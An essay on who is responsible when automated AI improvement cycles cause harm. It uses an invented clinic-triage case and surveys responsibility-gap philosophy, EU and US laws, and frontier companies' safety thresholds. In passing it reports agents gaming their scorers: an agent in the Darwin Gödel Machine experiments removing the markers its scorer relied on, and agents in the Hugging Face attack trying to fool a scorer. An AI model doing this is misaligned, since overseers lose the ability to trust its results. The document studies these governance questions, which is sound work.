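People had launched the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face only days before it happened. But a scheduled improvement cycle can cause harm months after anyone last touched it, and each person involved may have made only one or two of the six decisions. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether anyone is responsible in such cases. Most of their examples are weapons, lifts and cars, but the arguments also apply to improvement cycles.

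### The nightly job

The following case is invented. A company sells software that sorts patients' messages to their clinics into urgent and routine. Nurses read urgent messages within an hour and routine ones within two days. The software uses a language model from an outside supplier, which the company has trained further on old messages.

On 3 March, an engineer sets up a job to improve the model. At 2 a.m. every night, a schedule starts an agent that picks training data from recent messages and trains a new version. The agent tests this version on 2,000 old messages that a colleague collected and nurses labelled. If the new version sorts more of them correctly than the live version, the job installs it without human approval. The agent keeps notes on what worked and reads them the next night.

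The fourteenth version to pass the test goes live on 9 June. The agent had noticed that messages of fewer than ten words were often ambiguous, so it left them out of the training data. Only 40 of the 2,000 test messages are that short, compared with a fifth of all messages at the clinics.

| | Version 13 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 1,960 longer test messages | 1,804 | 1,840 |
| Correct on 40 short test messages | 36 | 20 |
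| Total score | 92% | 93% |
| Expected accuracy at the clinics | about 92% | about 85% |

On 10 June, a clinic complains that an urgent message arrived marked as routine. The manager who approved the job's computing budget receives the complaint and plans to look into it the following week. On 12 June, a patient writes "chest hurts, arm numb". Version 14 marks the message as routine, a nurse reads it a day later, and the patient has lasting heart damage.

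| Candidate | Part in the case |
|---|---|
| Engineer | Set the goal, the schedule and the rule that a higher score goes live, then moved to another team in mid-May |
| Manager | Approved the computing budget, received the complaint and could have restored version 13 |
| Author of the scorer | Collected the test messages and knew that few were short |
| Supplier | Provided a sound base model and told customers to test it before medical use |
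| Company | Employed all three people and had no rule about who takes over a job when its owner leaves |
| Agent | Left the short messages out of the training data |

### Why it matters who started the job

The immediate trigger for the cycle that produced version 14 was a clock reaching 2 a.m., but version 14 would not have existed if the engineer had not started the first cycle. It also depended on the manager's budget, the scorer and the supplier's model, so if causation alone made people responsible, nearly everyone involved would be.

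Starting a job also gives a person a reason to think about what could go wrong. In March, the engineer could not have foreseen that the agent would drop short messages three months later, but she could have foreseen that some version might do better on 2,000 old messages and worse on new ones, because this is a common problem with any fixed test. Whether the harm was foreseeable therefore depends on how specifically one describes it.

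She had the most power to prevent the harm in March, when she could have required a nurse to check each version. By June she had moved to another team and hadn't heard about the complaint. The manager had heard about it and could have restored version 13 in minutes. The person who starts a series has a lot of power over it at first and may have almost none by the end.

Holding people responsible for the jobs they start gives them an incentive to add checks and limits. But if only they are responsible, the manager has less reason to fund those checks, and whoever wrote the scorer has less reason to add short messages. Engineers might also start jobs from a shared account so that nobody's name appears.

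Finally, the patient needs someone to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and the more complex the system, the harder it is to say who was responsible. The engineer is a good person to ask first. She can explain why the job exists and why it installs versions without review, but not why the agent dropped the short messages. That reason may be in the agent's notes.

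Of the five reasons, this one best supports recording who started a job, and it doesn't require blaming anyone. The others make the engineer partly responsible, but they also apply to her colleagues.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do about them. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

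A machine that keeps learning while in use doesn't fit this division. Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns traffic patterns by trial and error and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. The delay was not a defect in the usual sense either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias describes the programmer's role as changing from writer of code to "creator of software organisms". He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot bridge.

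The nightly job seems to fit. The engineer did not write version 14 and could not have predicted what the agent would leave out. Each night's choice of data also depended on notes from earlier nights, which did not exist when she configured the job.

However, Matthias's argument relies partly on cases where nobody could have supervised the machine. No person can direct sixteen lifts in a 90-floor building in real time, and a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas is used because no pathologist is available. The nightly job produced 14 new versions in 14 weeks, so a nurse could have tried each one on a sample of that week's messages before it went live. This might have taken an hour or two a week. The company lost control over what went live because it chose not to pay for these checks, and that choice was predictable and easy to reverse.

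Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly explaining their dangers. Here he shifts the question from the machine's particular error to the decision to put it into use, as several of his critics do.

### Replies to the gap

Arguments for a responsibility gap often rule out the possible bearers of responsibility one by one. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime, and considers candidates such as its designers and the commanding officer. According to Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, such arguments rule out the commander because he did not control the machine's decision, and the machine because it cannot bear responsibility.

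Himmelreich defines an important kind of responsibility gap by three conditions:

- A "merely minimal agent", which can decide and act but cannot be responsible, does something.
- Nobody is responsible for what it did.
- If a human had done the same thing, that person would be responsible.

The agent in the nightly job plausibly meets the first condition. The third condition also holds, because an employee who dropped the short messages and released the result without checking it would have been careless. So whether there is a responsibility gap depends on whether any of the people involved are responsible.

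Himmelreich thinks a commander can be responsible, because he controls the risk of harm even when he doesn't control the particular harm. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if she can give an order that would make it occur in all relevantly similar situations, and it would occur in none of them without the order. The engineer controlled whether clinics would receive versions that nobody had reviewed, because they would receive them if her job was running and not otherwise. She did not control whether the model would misjudge this patient's message, since with slightly different data the agent might have produced a harmless version 14.

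This is a good answer to the claim that she had no control, but Himmelreich deliberately sets aside the question of knowledge. A defender of the responsibility gap could still argue that she had no way of knowing how poor the test was. That argument would be weak in the invented case, because her colleague knew and she could have asked him. It would be stronger if the test had looked representative to everyone and the clinics' patients had later changed how they wrote.

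Others deny that technology creates a gap at all. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, disagrees both with pessimists, who want to scale back or halt the use of AI, and with optimists, who accept that there is a gap and hope to bridge it. The nightly job gives this view some support, because its main failings were an unrepresentative test, the lack of an owner and a complaint left for a week, all of which could happen in a company that used no AI. Kiener (2025) argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with many agents responsible for the same harm. That fits the case better than a gap does, though it doesn't settle how much responsibility each agent bears.

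*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some are welcome. The argument is most plausible when every option would do serious harm and the person choosing would bear heavy blame whatever she did. The engineer faced no such dilemma, because a weekly check would have taken very little effort.

The remaining answer is to hold the company responsible. Between them, its employees knew everything they needed to prevent the harm. The person who wrote the scorer knew about the short messages, the engineer knew that the total score decided everything, and the manager knew about the complaint. Only the company could have combined this knowledge, and it can compensate the patient and change its procedures.

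Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can be morally responsible. Himmelreich notes that some treat organisations, like machines, as merely minimal agents. On that view, blaming the company would only move the responsibility gap from the machine to the company. The law can make a company pay without settling this dispute, because paying is a matter of liability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns people often confuse with responsibility.

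### Many hands

Even if several people are responsible, it can be hard to say what each is responsible for. Thompson (1980) calls this the problem of many hands, using the example of government, where many officials contribute to a decision in different ways. He argues that assigning responsibility by rank or to the whole group distorts it. He would look at each person's causal contribution and whether they acted willingly, and then examine the excuses that go with each.

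In the case of the nightly job, the engineer could make an excuse about causation by saying that someone else would have set up the same job anyway. This excuse is weak, because someone else might have included a review. The manager could make an excuse about will or knowledge by saying that he only approved a budget and knew nothing about the test. This excuse is fairly good until 10 June, when he received the complaint, and poor afterwards.

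Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum, one of the paper's authors, described in 1996. All four could appear in the company's response to the patient. The first is "many hands", where responsibility is spread across many people. The second is the attitude that software always has bugs, which here would become "no model is perfect". The third is using the computer as a scapegoat, which the company could do by saying that the AI chose the data. The fourth is ownership without liability, where a company owns and profits from software but accepts no liability for what it does.

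The problem also makes it harder to prevent the next failure. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, says that it hinders efforts to investigate and correct what went wrong. If the company apologises for "the system" and nobody finds out that the test had too few short messages, version 15 could have the same fault.

### The moral crumple zone

Requiring a person to start every cycle would not necessarily have stopped version 14. Suppose the company has a night-shift employee press a button at 2 a.m. to start the cycle and another when the test is finished. She sees two numbers, 92 and 93, and approves the higher one. She would have approved version 14 in the same way, and her name would now be on the approval.

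*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They believed there was too much water in the system, partly because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while that software was in control. Press coverage soon turned to the safety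 driver, who may have been looking at her phone. The local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. When Elish wrote about the case, the driver was facing possible criminal charges.

Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, software errors caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, and people sued the manufacturer. By the time the accidents became public, after months of inquiry, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

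In the two accidents she examines most closely, Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner, the automated systems largely did what their designers intended. The nightly job also worked as intended. The schedule ran on time, the test added up the score correctly, and the rule installed the version with the higher total. Someone looking for a malfunction would find none and might well blame the employee who pressed the button.

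The same warning doesn't excuse the engineer, who had real control in March because she wrote the rule and decided what the job could do without review. The night-shift employee starts more cycles than the engineer did but has no say in how they work.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions that control must meet to support responsibility. They developed the conditions for weapons but also intend them for other autonomous systems.

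*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons and the facts that matter in the situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Whether a system meets the tracking requirement therefore depends on what it would do in different circumstances.

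The reason that mattered in the nightly job was that patients in danger need help quickly, however briefly they write. The job responded only to the total score. The score may have reflected that need for 13 versions, but the job had no way to respond if it stopped doing so. The job therefore failed the condition in March, long before it harmed anyone. The test results included a fall from 36 to 20 correct out of 40, which is far too large to put down to chance. A rule that checked short messages separately would have rejected version 14.

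*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap when programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

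The nightly job has the same fault. The person who wrote the scorer knew it covered few short messages but assumed the engineer would have each version checked. The engineer, who knew the job was hers, assumed the test resembled real messages. After mid-May, nobody regarded the job as theirs.

Neither condition requires a person to be present at 2 a.m. A person can have control from a distance, and someone who is present but presses a button by reflex doesn't have it. Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice, as it does for a driver who was too drunk to drive safely but had chosen to drink. Similarly, the engineer may be responsible for not knowing about problems in June if she carelessly arranged things in March so that nobody would tell her about them.

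The conditions also suggest practical changes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that separate lanes can make up for a self-driving car's inability to deal safely with cyclists. The company could likewise send every short message straight to a nurse until its test covers them properly. To satisfy tracing, it could name one person who understands the test's limits and accepts responsibility for the job. Deciding how much responsiveness is enough is harder. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this depends on the context, so the company would still have to decide how many kinds of message to test separately.

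### Three ways to assign responsibility

If the *first starter* is to blame, the engineer is responsible for the harm. This rule is simple and encourages people to set up jobs carefully. But it doesn't account for the manager's delay or the weak test, and it doesn't settle who is responsible if the first starter is an agent.

If *whoever could have stopped it* is to blame, the main candidate is the manager, who had a warning and the power to act on it. This rule still works when an agent has started the cycles itself, as long as someone could have noticed and intervened. But a manager who never reads complaints could say that he didn't know, so the rule also has to cover people who should have known.

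The third approach shares responsibility across the six decisions. The engineer would be responsible for the goal, the start and the acceptance rule, and her colleague for the scorer. The manager would be responsible for the resources and, from 10 June, for not stopping the job. The company would be responsible for leaving the job without an owner and would compensate the patient. The engineer would also be mainly responsible for the agent's choice of data, because she had decided that nobody needed to review it.

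Sharing responsibility avoids the vagueness that Thompson criticises in collective responsibility if each person answers fully for their own decision, and not for a sixth of the harm. It is the fairest of the three in this case because it includes both the manager's failure to act and the decisions that made that failure so dangerous, but it also needs by far the most information.

### What the log must record

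An ordinary log might contain only this about version 14: "9 June, 02:00. Started by: service account. Score 93, previous 92. Installed." The entry is accurate, but it doesn't include anyone's name, and several people may use that account. Each way of assigning responsibility requires more information than this entry contains.

| Who answers | Facts the log must record |
|---|---|
| The first starter | Who wrote the standing instruction, when, and with whose permission; its exact wording and any later changes; what the writer knew about the scorer |
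| Whoever could have stopped it | When each version went live; every warning, who received it and when; who could stop the job or restore an older version |
| Those who made the six decisions | All of the above, plus who built the scorer and what it leaves out; who approved the resources; which data the agent chose; the detailed results behind each acceptance |

The log should also record what triggered each cycle and which standing instruction, if any, the cycle ran under. The agent must not be able to edit the log, because an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments removed the markers its scorer relied on.

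A log can record what people did much more easily than what they understood, so the company could have the engineer write down, before the first run, what the test doesn't cover and who will receive complaints. It could also make each standing instruction expire after 30 days unless a named person renews it. The nightly job would then have come up for renewal on 2 April, 2 May and 1 June. The engineer had left by 1 June, so the job would have stopped then, eight days before version 14 went live, unless someone else had taken it on.

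## What laws and company rules say about who answers for a cycle

The log in the nightly-job case might have listed only a service account, and few rules would have required more than that. Laws on AI mostly place duties on a company because it sold or used a model, or trained one with a great deal of computing power. The AI companies' own safety policies depend on how capable their models are or how fast research is moving. California's SB 53 comes closest to addressing who starts a cycle, because it covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a very large model. In practice, that means a company, not the employee or program that began the run.

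### The provider under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the *provider*. This is the person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If the nightly job's company supplies version 14 to clinics, the company is the provider, whether an engineer, a schedule or the agent began the training. The agent can't be the provider because the provider must be a person or organisation.

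This settles who answers for a model once it is on sale, but improvement cycles mostly run before then. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. A recital (an explanatory note before the legal text) also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. But under the same recital, the most powerful models should always be subject to the relevant duties. It is therefore unclear what duties a company would have under the Act for a frontier model it used only to build the next one.

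The EU AI Act's duties for *general-purpose models*, which can perform many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. The strictest duties cover models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that a model will reach it, which can happen before training ends. The provider must also assess risks that arise from development. Because the notification covers a model, a company doesn't file one for each improvement cycle.

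The Act has separate rules for *high-risk* systems. They may cover the software in the nightly-job case, since the Act lists emergency triage of patients as high-risk. The EU postponed these rules in July 2026, and they won't apply before December 2027. Once they apply, a provider can describe in advance how a learning system may change, and changes that fit the description won't need a new assessment. Like a standing instruction, one approval can then cover many later changes. The company's description would presumably not include a sharp fall in accuracy on short messages.

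### How much retraining makes a new provider

The company that runs the nightly job built its software on another company's model. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a model provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A common estimate of the operations in a training run is 6 × the number of weights × the number of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Suppose the supplier trained a model with 30 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and the nightly job retrains it on 50 million tokens:

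- Original training: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations
- A third of that: 9 × 10²³ operations
- One night: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁷) = 9 × 10¹⁸ operations

Even if every night counted towards one running total, the company would need 100,000 nights, or about 274 years, to pass the limit. If the company couldn't find out or estimate how much computing the supplier had used, a fixed limit would apply instead. For a model without systemic risk, that limit is a third of 10²³ operations, which the nightly job would reach in about ten years.

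The guidelines are meant to spare small companies from duties designed for large developers, and they do that well. But computing power has little to do with what went wrong in the nightly job, where leaving out some short messages slightly reduced the computation needed for training. Harness edits involve no training, so an agent could rewrite its harness thousands of times, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, without coming closer to the limit.

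If a company instead keeps training its own model, the guidelines treat everything it does to the model after the large pretraining run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A frontier company can therefore run hundreds of improvement cycles and still have one model with one provider under the guidelines.

### Software that changes after sale

The patient would probably get more from the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. The patient would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone at the company was careless.

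A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale, but it loses this defence if the defect came from a software update under its control. Version 14 was such an update, because the company had authorised the job that installed it. The company would therefore be liable regardless of whether the engineer, the schedule or the agent started the cycle.

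A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. If a reseller had set up its own retraining job without the company's consent, the reseller could be liable instead of the company.

Under the directive, once a patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the order covers only evidence the company has, so a company that never recorded what triggered a cycle has no record of the trigger to hand over. A court may still ease the patient's burden of proof when a case is technically very complex.

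The directive doesn't apply to models that stay inside the company, because they never go on the market. Also, only individual people can claim compensation under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI.

### California's rules on internal use and autonomy

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models used inside the company. It applies to a *frontier developer*, a person or company that has trained or begun to train a model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to do so. Later training counts towards the total. A company that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would be covered, although neither stage alone passes the threshold.

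The words about initiating training seem intended to cover unfinished runs, and they don't require anyone to find out how a run began. If an agent started a run on a company's computers without being asked, the company would presumably still be the developer, since it would have trained the model with its own computers.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must send summaries of their assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

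Under this law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The nightly job falls far short of that. The attack on Hugging Face might also fall short, since most of the incidents a developer must report involve death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the agents' attempts to fool the scorer qualify.

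Another California law, AB 316, has no size threshold. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A defendant therefore can't argue that the agent chose the data by itself, even if the model was never on sale. If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI in California, OpenAI could not have used the agents' autonomy as a defense.

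AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the machine acted alone, but it doesn't decide who is to blame. A defendant may still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others were at fault. Matthias's case for a responsibility gap rests largely on harms that nobody could have predicted, so a company could still use his strongest argument in court if it showed that the particular harm was unforeseeable.

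### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's SB 53, including the duty to manage risks from internal use, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits of whether large developers follow their safety frameworks. An auditor could check records of who started each series of cycles, but only if the developer's framework called for them. No audits are due in 2026.

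| Rule | Who has the duty | Does it reach models used only inside the company? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The provider | Mostly not, and unclear for the most powerful models | In force |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, or someone who substantially modifies the product | No | Covers products that go on sale after 9 December |
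| California SB 53 | The company that trained a very large model or began to | Yes | In force |
| California AB 316 | Anyone sued over AI they developed, modified or used | Yes | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | If the developer's framework covers them | No audits due yet |

### Company thresholds for AI research

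The frontier companies' policies address self-improvement more directly. Each sets a level of capability or speed at which the company plans to take further safety measures. The OpenAI thresholds below come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | What crosses the threshold | What the company plans to do |
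|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Apply stricter security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate | Tighten security and review the safety case for large-scale internal use |
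| Google DeepMind, automation | A model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same review, with still tighter security |
| Anthropic | A model could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Record and monitor AI development, do more security and alignment work, and report on it |

OpenAI's Critical level gives the example of a model generation that took about 20 weeks in 2024 and would now take four, a roughly fivefold speedup. A twofold speedup would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's speed criterion.

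In every case, the company decides whether it has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal governance bodies. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's chief executive and board can block major steps, and so can the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the added power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

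None of these thresholds depends on who starts the work. A company could cross every speed-based threshold even if its researchers began every project. An agent that began its own improvement cycles unasked would arguably be more worrying, even if the cycles achieved little, but in that case it would cross none of the thresholds.

### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

Before February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched each level of capability with required safeguards and committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't keep risk acceptable, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the capability threshold for ASL-3 safeguards or those safeguards were in place.

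That system depended on knowing when a model had crossed a threshold, such as the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge.

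According to thezvi, Anthropic's reason for the new policy was that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued. Under the policy, Anthropic would hold back on safety grounds only if it was in the lead. thezvi calls the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He objects that it no longer requires anything to happen before a model's release, and that Anthropic no longer requires itself to keep the practical ability to pause.

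An Anthropic employee defends the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought the pledge was unbreakable. But a revisable pledge still has some force, because the company has to revise it in public and explain why, as Anthropic did.

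The wording matters more under SB 53, which requires a large developer in California to follow the framework it publishes. thezvi wonders whether Anthropic calls its new targets "goals" so that missing one would not violate SB 53 or the RAISE Act. He offers no evidence of this motive, but a law that enforces a company's own promises gives the company a reason to promise less.

Anthropic's old policy could have required it to pause, but the decision is now Anthropic's own. In April, the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, and it used that freedom to postpone its next pretraining run.

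### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

Anthropic's current threshold became the subject of a dispute in November, around the time METR published its estimate that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, compares the documents Anthropic filed for its stock market listing:

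- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

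Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which draws on a Gizmodo report, describes the same change between the November filings. It adds that there is no evidence that Anthropic has built a system that can improve itself autonomously.

The day before the last filing, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy applies when Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling. Zinner sees a good reason to include expectations: benchmark scores show how fast research was going when researchers built the tested models, so a company that waited for the scores could act too late.

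METR considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold earlier, with its mid-July models, although according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold "has already been crossed". Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

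Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the present pace with. Anthropic's policy uses both the progress it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Suppose a company's benchmark index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, which is 1.9 times the old pace. If the company had once sustained 12 points a year for a long period without AI, the present pace is only about 1.6 times that. The choice of period matters a great deal because Anthropic, in its August risk report, was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the speed-up of 2025.

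The policy also requires that AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. The redactions in METR's report make both conditions hard for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that the redactions also cover Anthropic's forecasts for future models, on which the November decision partly rests. The filing doesn't identify those models or give the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

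The outcome depends even more on what has to double. In April, Anthropic clarified that it means the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. Cotra estimates how much more productive researchers would have to become to double that rate. She assumes that better software and more computing power used to contribute equally to progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. She also assumes that software progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so labour would have to become 3² = 9 times as productive. Other plausible inputs give a range of about 4 to 9, and she thinks the present figure may be near 10, because good ideas become harder to find.

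If these assumptions are roughly right, a threshold based on researchers' productivity would have been crossed long before one based on progress. The assumptions are simple, though, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain.

Anthropic's earlier assessments are a reason to be cautious about leaving such decisions to the company. In its review of the February risk report, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this partly on evidence that emerged after the report.

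The November decision doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything. Its policy calls for "eyes on everything", a state in which the company records critical AI development work and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. Anthropic also plans more ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and better testing of its safeguards. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. After meeting the threshold, Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Zinner found no announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

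### Whether any rule requires a record of starts

None of these laws or policies explicitly requires a company to record who or what started an improvement cycle. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how much computing power and time the training took, and SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments. A company could comply with both laws and still not know whether an engineer or an AI agent started a particular run.

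The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems contain a precedent. Systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data will have to log when each use starts and ends and who checked the results. These records cover use rather than training, but they show that legislators are willing to require this kind of detail where they consider a technology dangerous enough.

Anthropic's "eyes on everything" plan would come close if the company recorded what triggered each piece of work. But this record would be voluntary and internal, so an injured person or a regulator might never see it.

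### Proposals that would require one

Several proposals would in practice require a record of each cycle's start, though not explicitly. In his November essay, Amodei sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, as Mathur explains, and regulators could block either step. To enforce this, a regulator would need to know when training or internal use began. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents the principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal law that would override the states' rules.

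Similarly, to confirm that Anthropic had kept to its own 14-day wait, an outside evaluator would need to know when the training run ended and when anyone or anything first used the new model in research on future models. If an agent can start research under a standing instruction, the log also has to record when the agent does so.

凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, quotes Anthropic's filing of 2 November. In it, the company says it doesn't intend to let Claude design and develop frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight and an adequate understanding of the process, even if this becomes technically possible. It was therefore also considering a policy change to keep people in control of frontier development. The policy would have to define control. If it only required a person to give the first instruction, an agent could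 run every later cycle for a year and the company would still comply.

Outside the companies, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to develop risk thresholds and procedures for raising the alarm when systems can modify themselves. It notes that there is no agreement on what should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. A good trigger would be an improvement cycle that no instruction covers, which may be easier to recognise than a doubling of the pace of research if someone has kept the records.

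Researchers could begin by stating in their own papers what triggered each run. Chen and colleagues propose a reporting standard for studies of self-improvement that links each claim to the evidence it needs. For instance, a claim that a system improves repeatably needs at least two independent reruns of the whole loop. Adding the trigger to the standard's requirements would create almost no extra work.

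A legislature could also extend the summaries that SB 53 already requires. They might give the number of series that employees started, the number that agents started under a standing instruction, and the number for which nobody could find an instruction. If a company reported 9,000, 400 and 2 for one quarter, the regulator would want to know about the two series with no known instruction.

### Cost and secrecy

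Storing the records would cost little, though companies would likely object to the expense because a frontier company runs thousands of short loops. At one kilobyte per entry, even a million cycles a day would produce only one gigabyte of logs, much less than a phone can hold. The software that starts a cycle could write the entry.

Checking that the entries are true and having people read them would cost more. A law could limit that cost by requiring a named person only for each standing instruction and each first start, with automatic entries for the rest. It could also exempt smaller developers, as SB 53 does, but then it wouldn't cover the company in the nightly-job case, whose software injured someone.

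Secrecy is a harder objection to answer. A competitor could learn a lot about a company's plans from a list of the projects the company started last month. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as one reason for the redactions in METR's report.

That is a good argument against publishing the full log, but a weaker one against keeping it or showing it to a regulator. SB 53 already keeps developers' summaries of internal risks out of California's public records. Totals like the three in the example would reveal little about a company's methods.

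When records are confidential, the public has to rely on whoever is allowed to read them, as it did with METR's assessment. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi supports the idea. A subpoena could bring out records that Anthropic already has, but it couldn't show who started a cycle if nobody had logged it.
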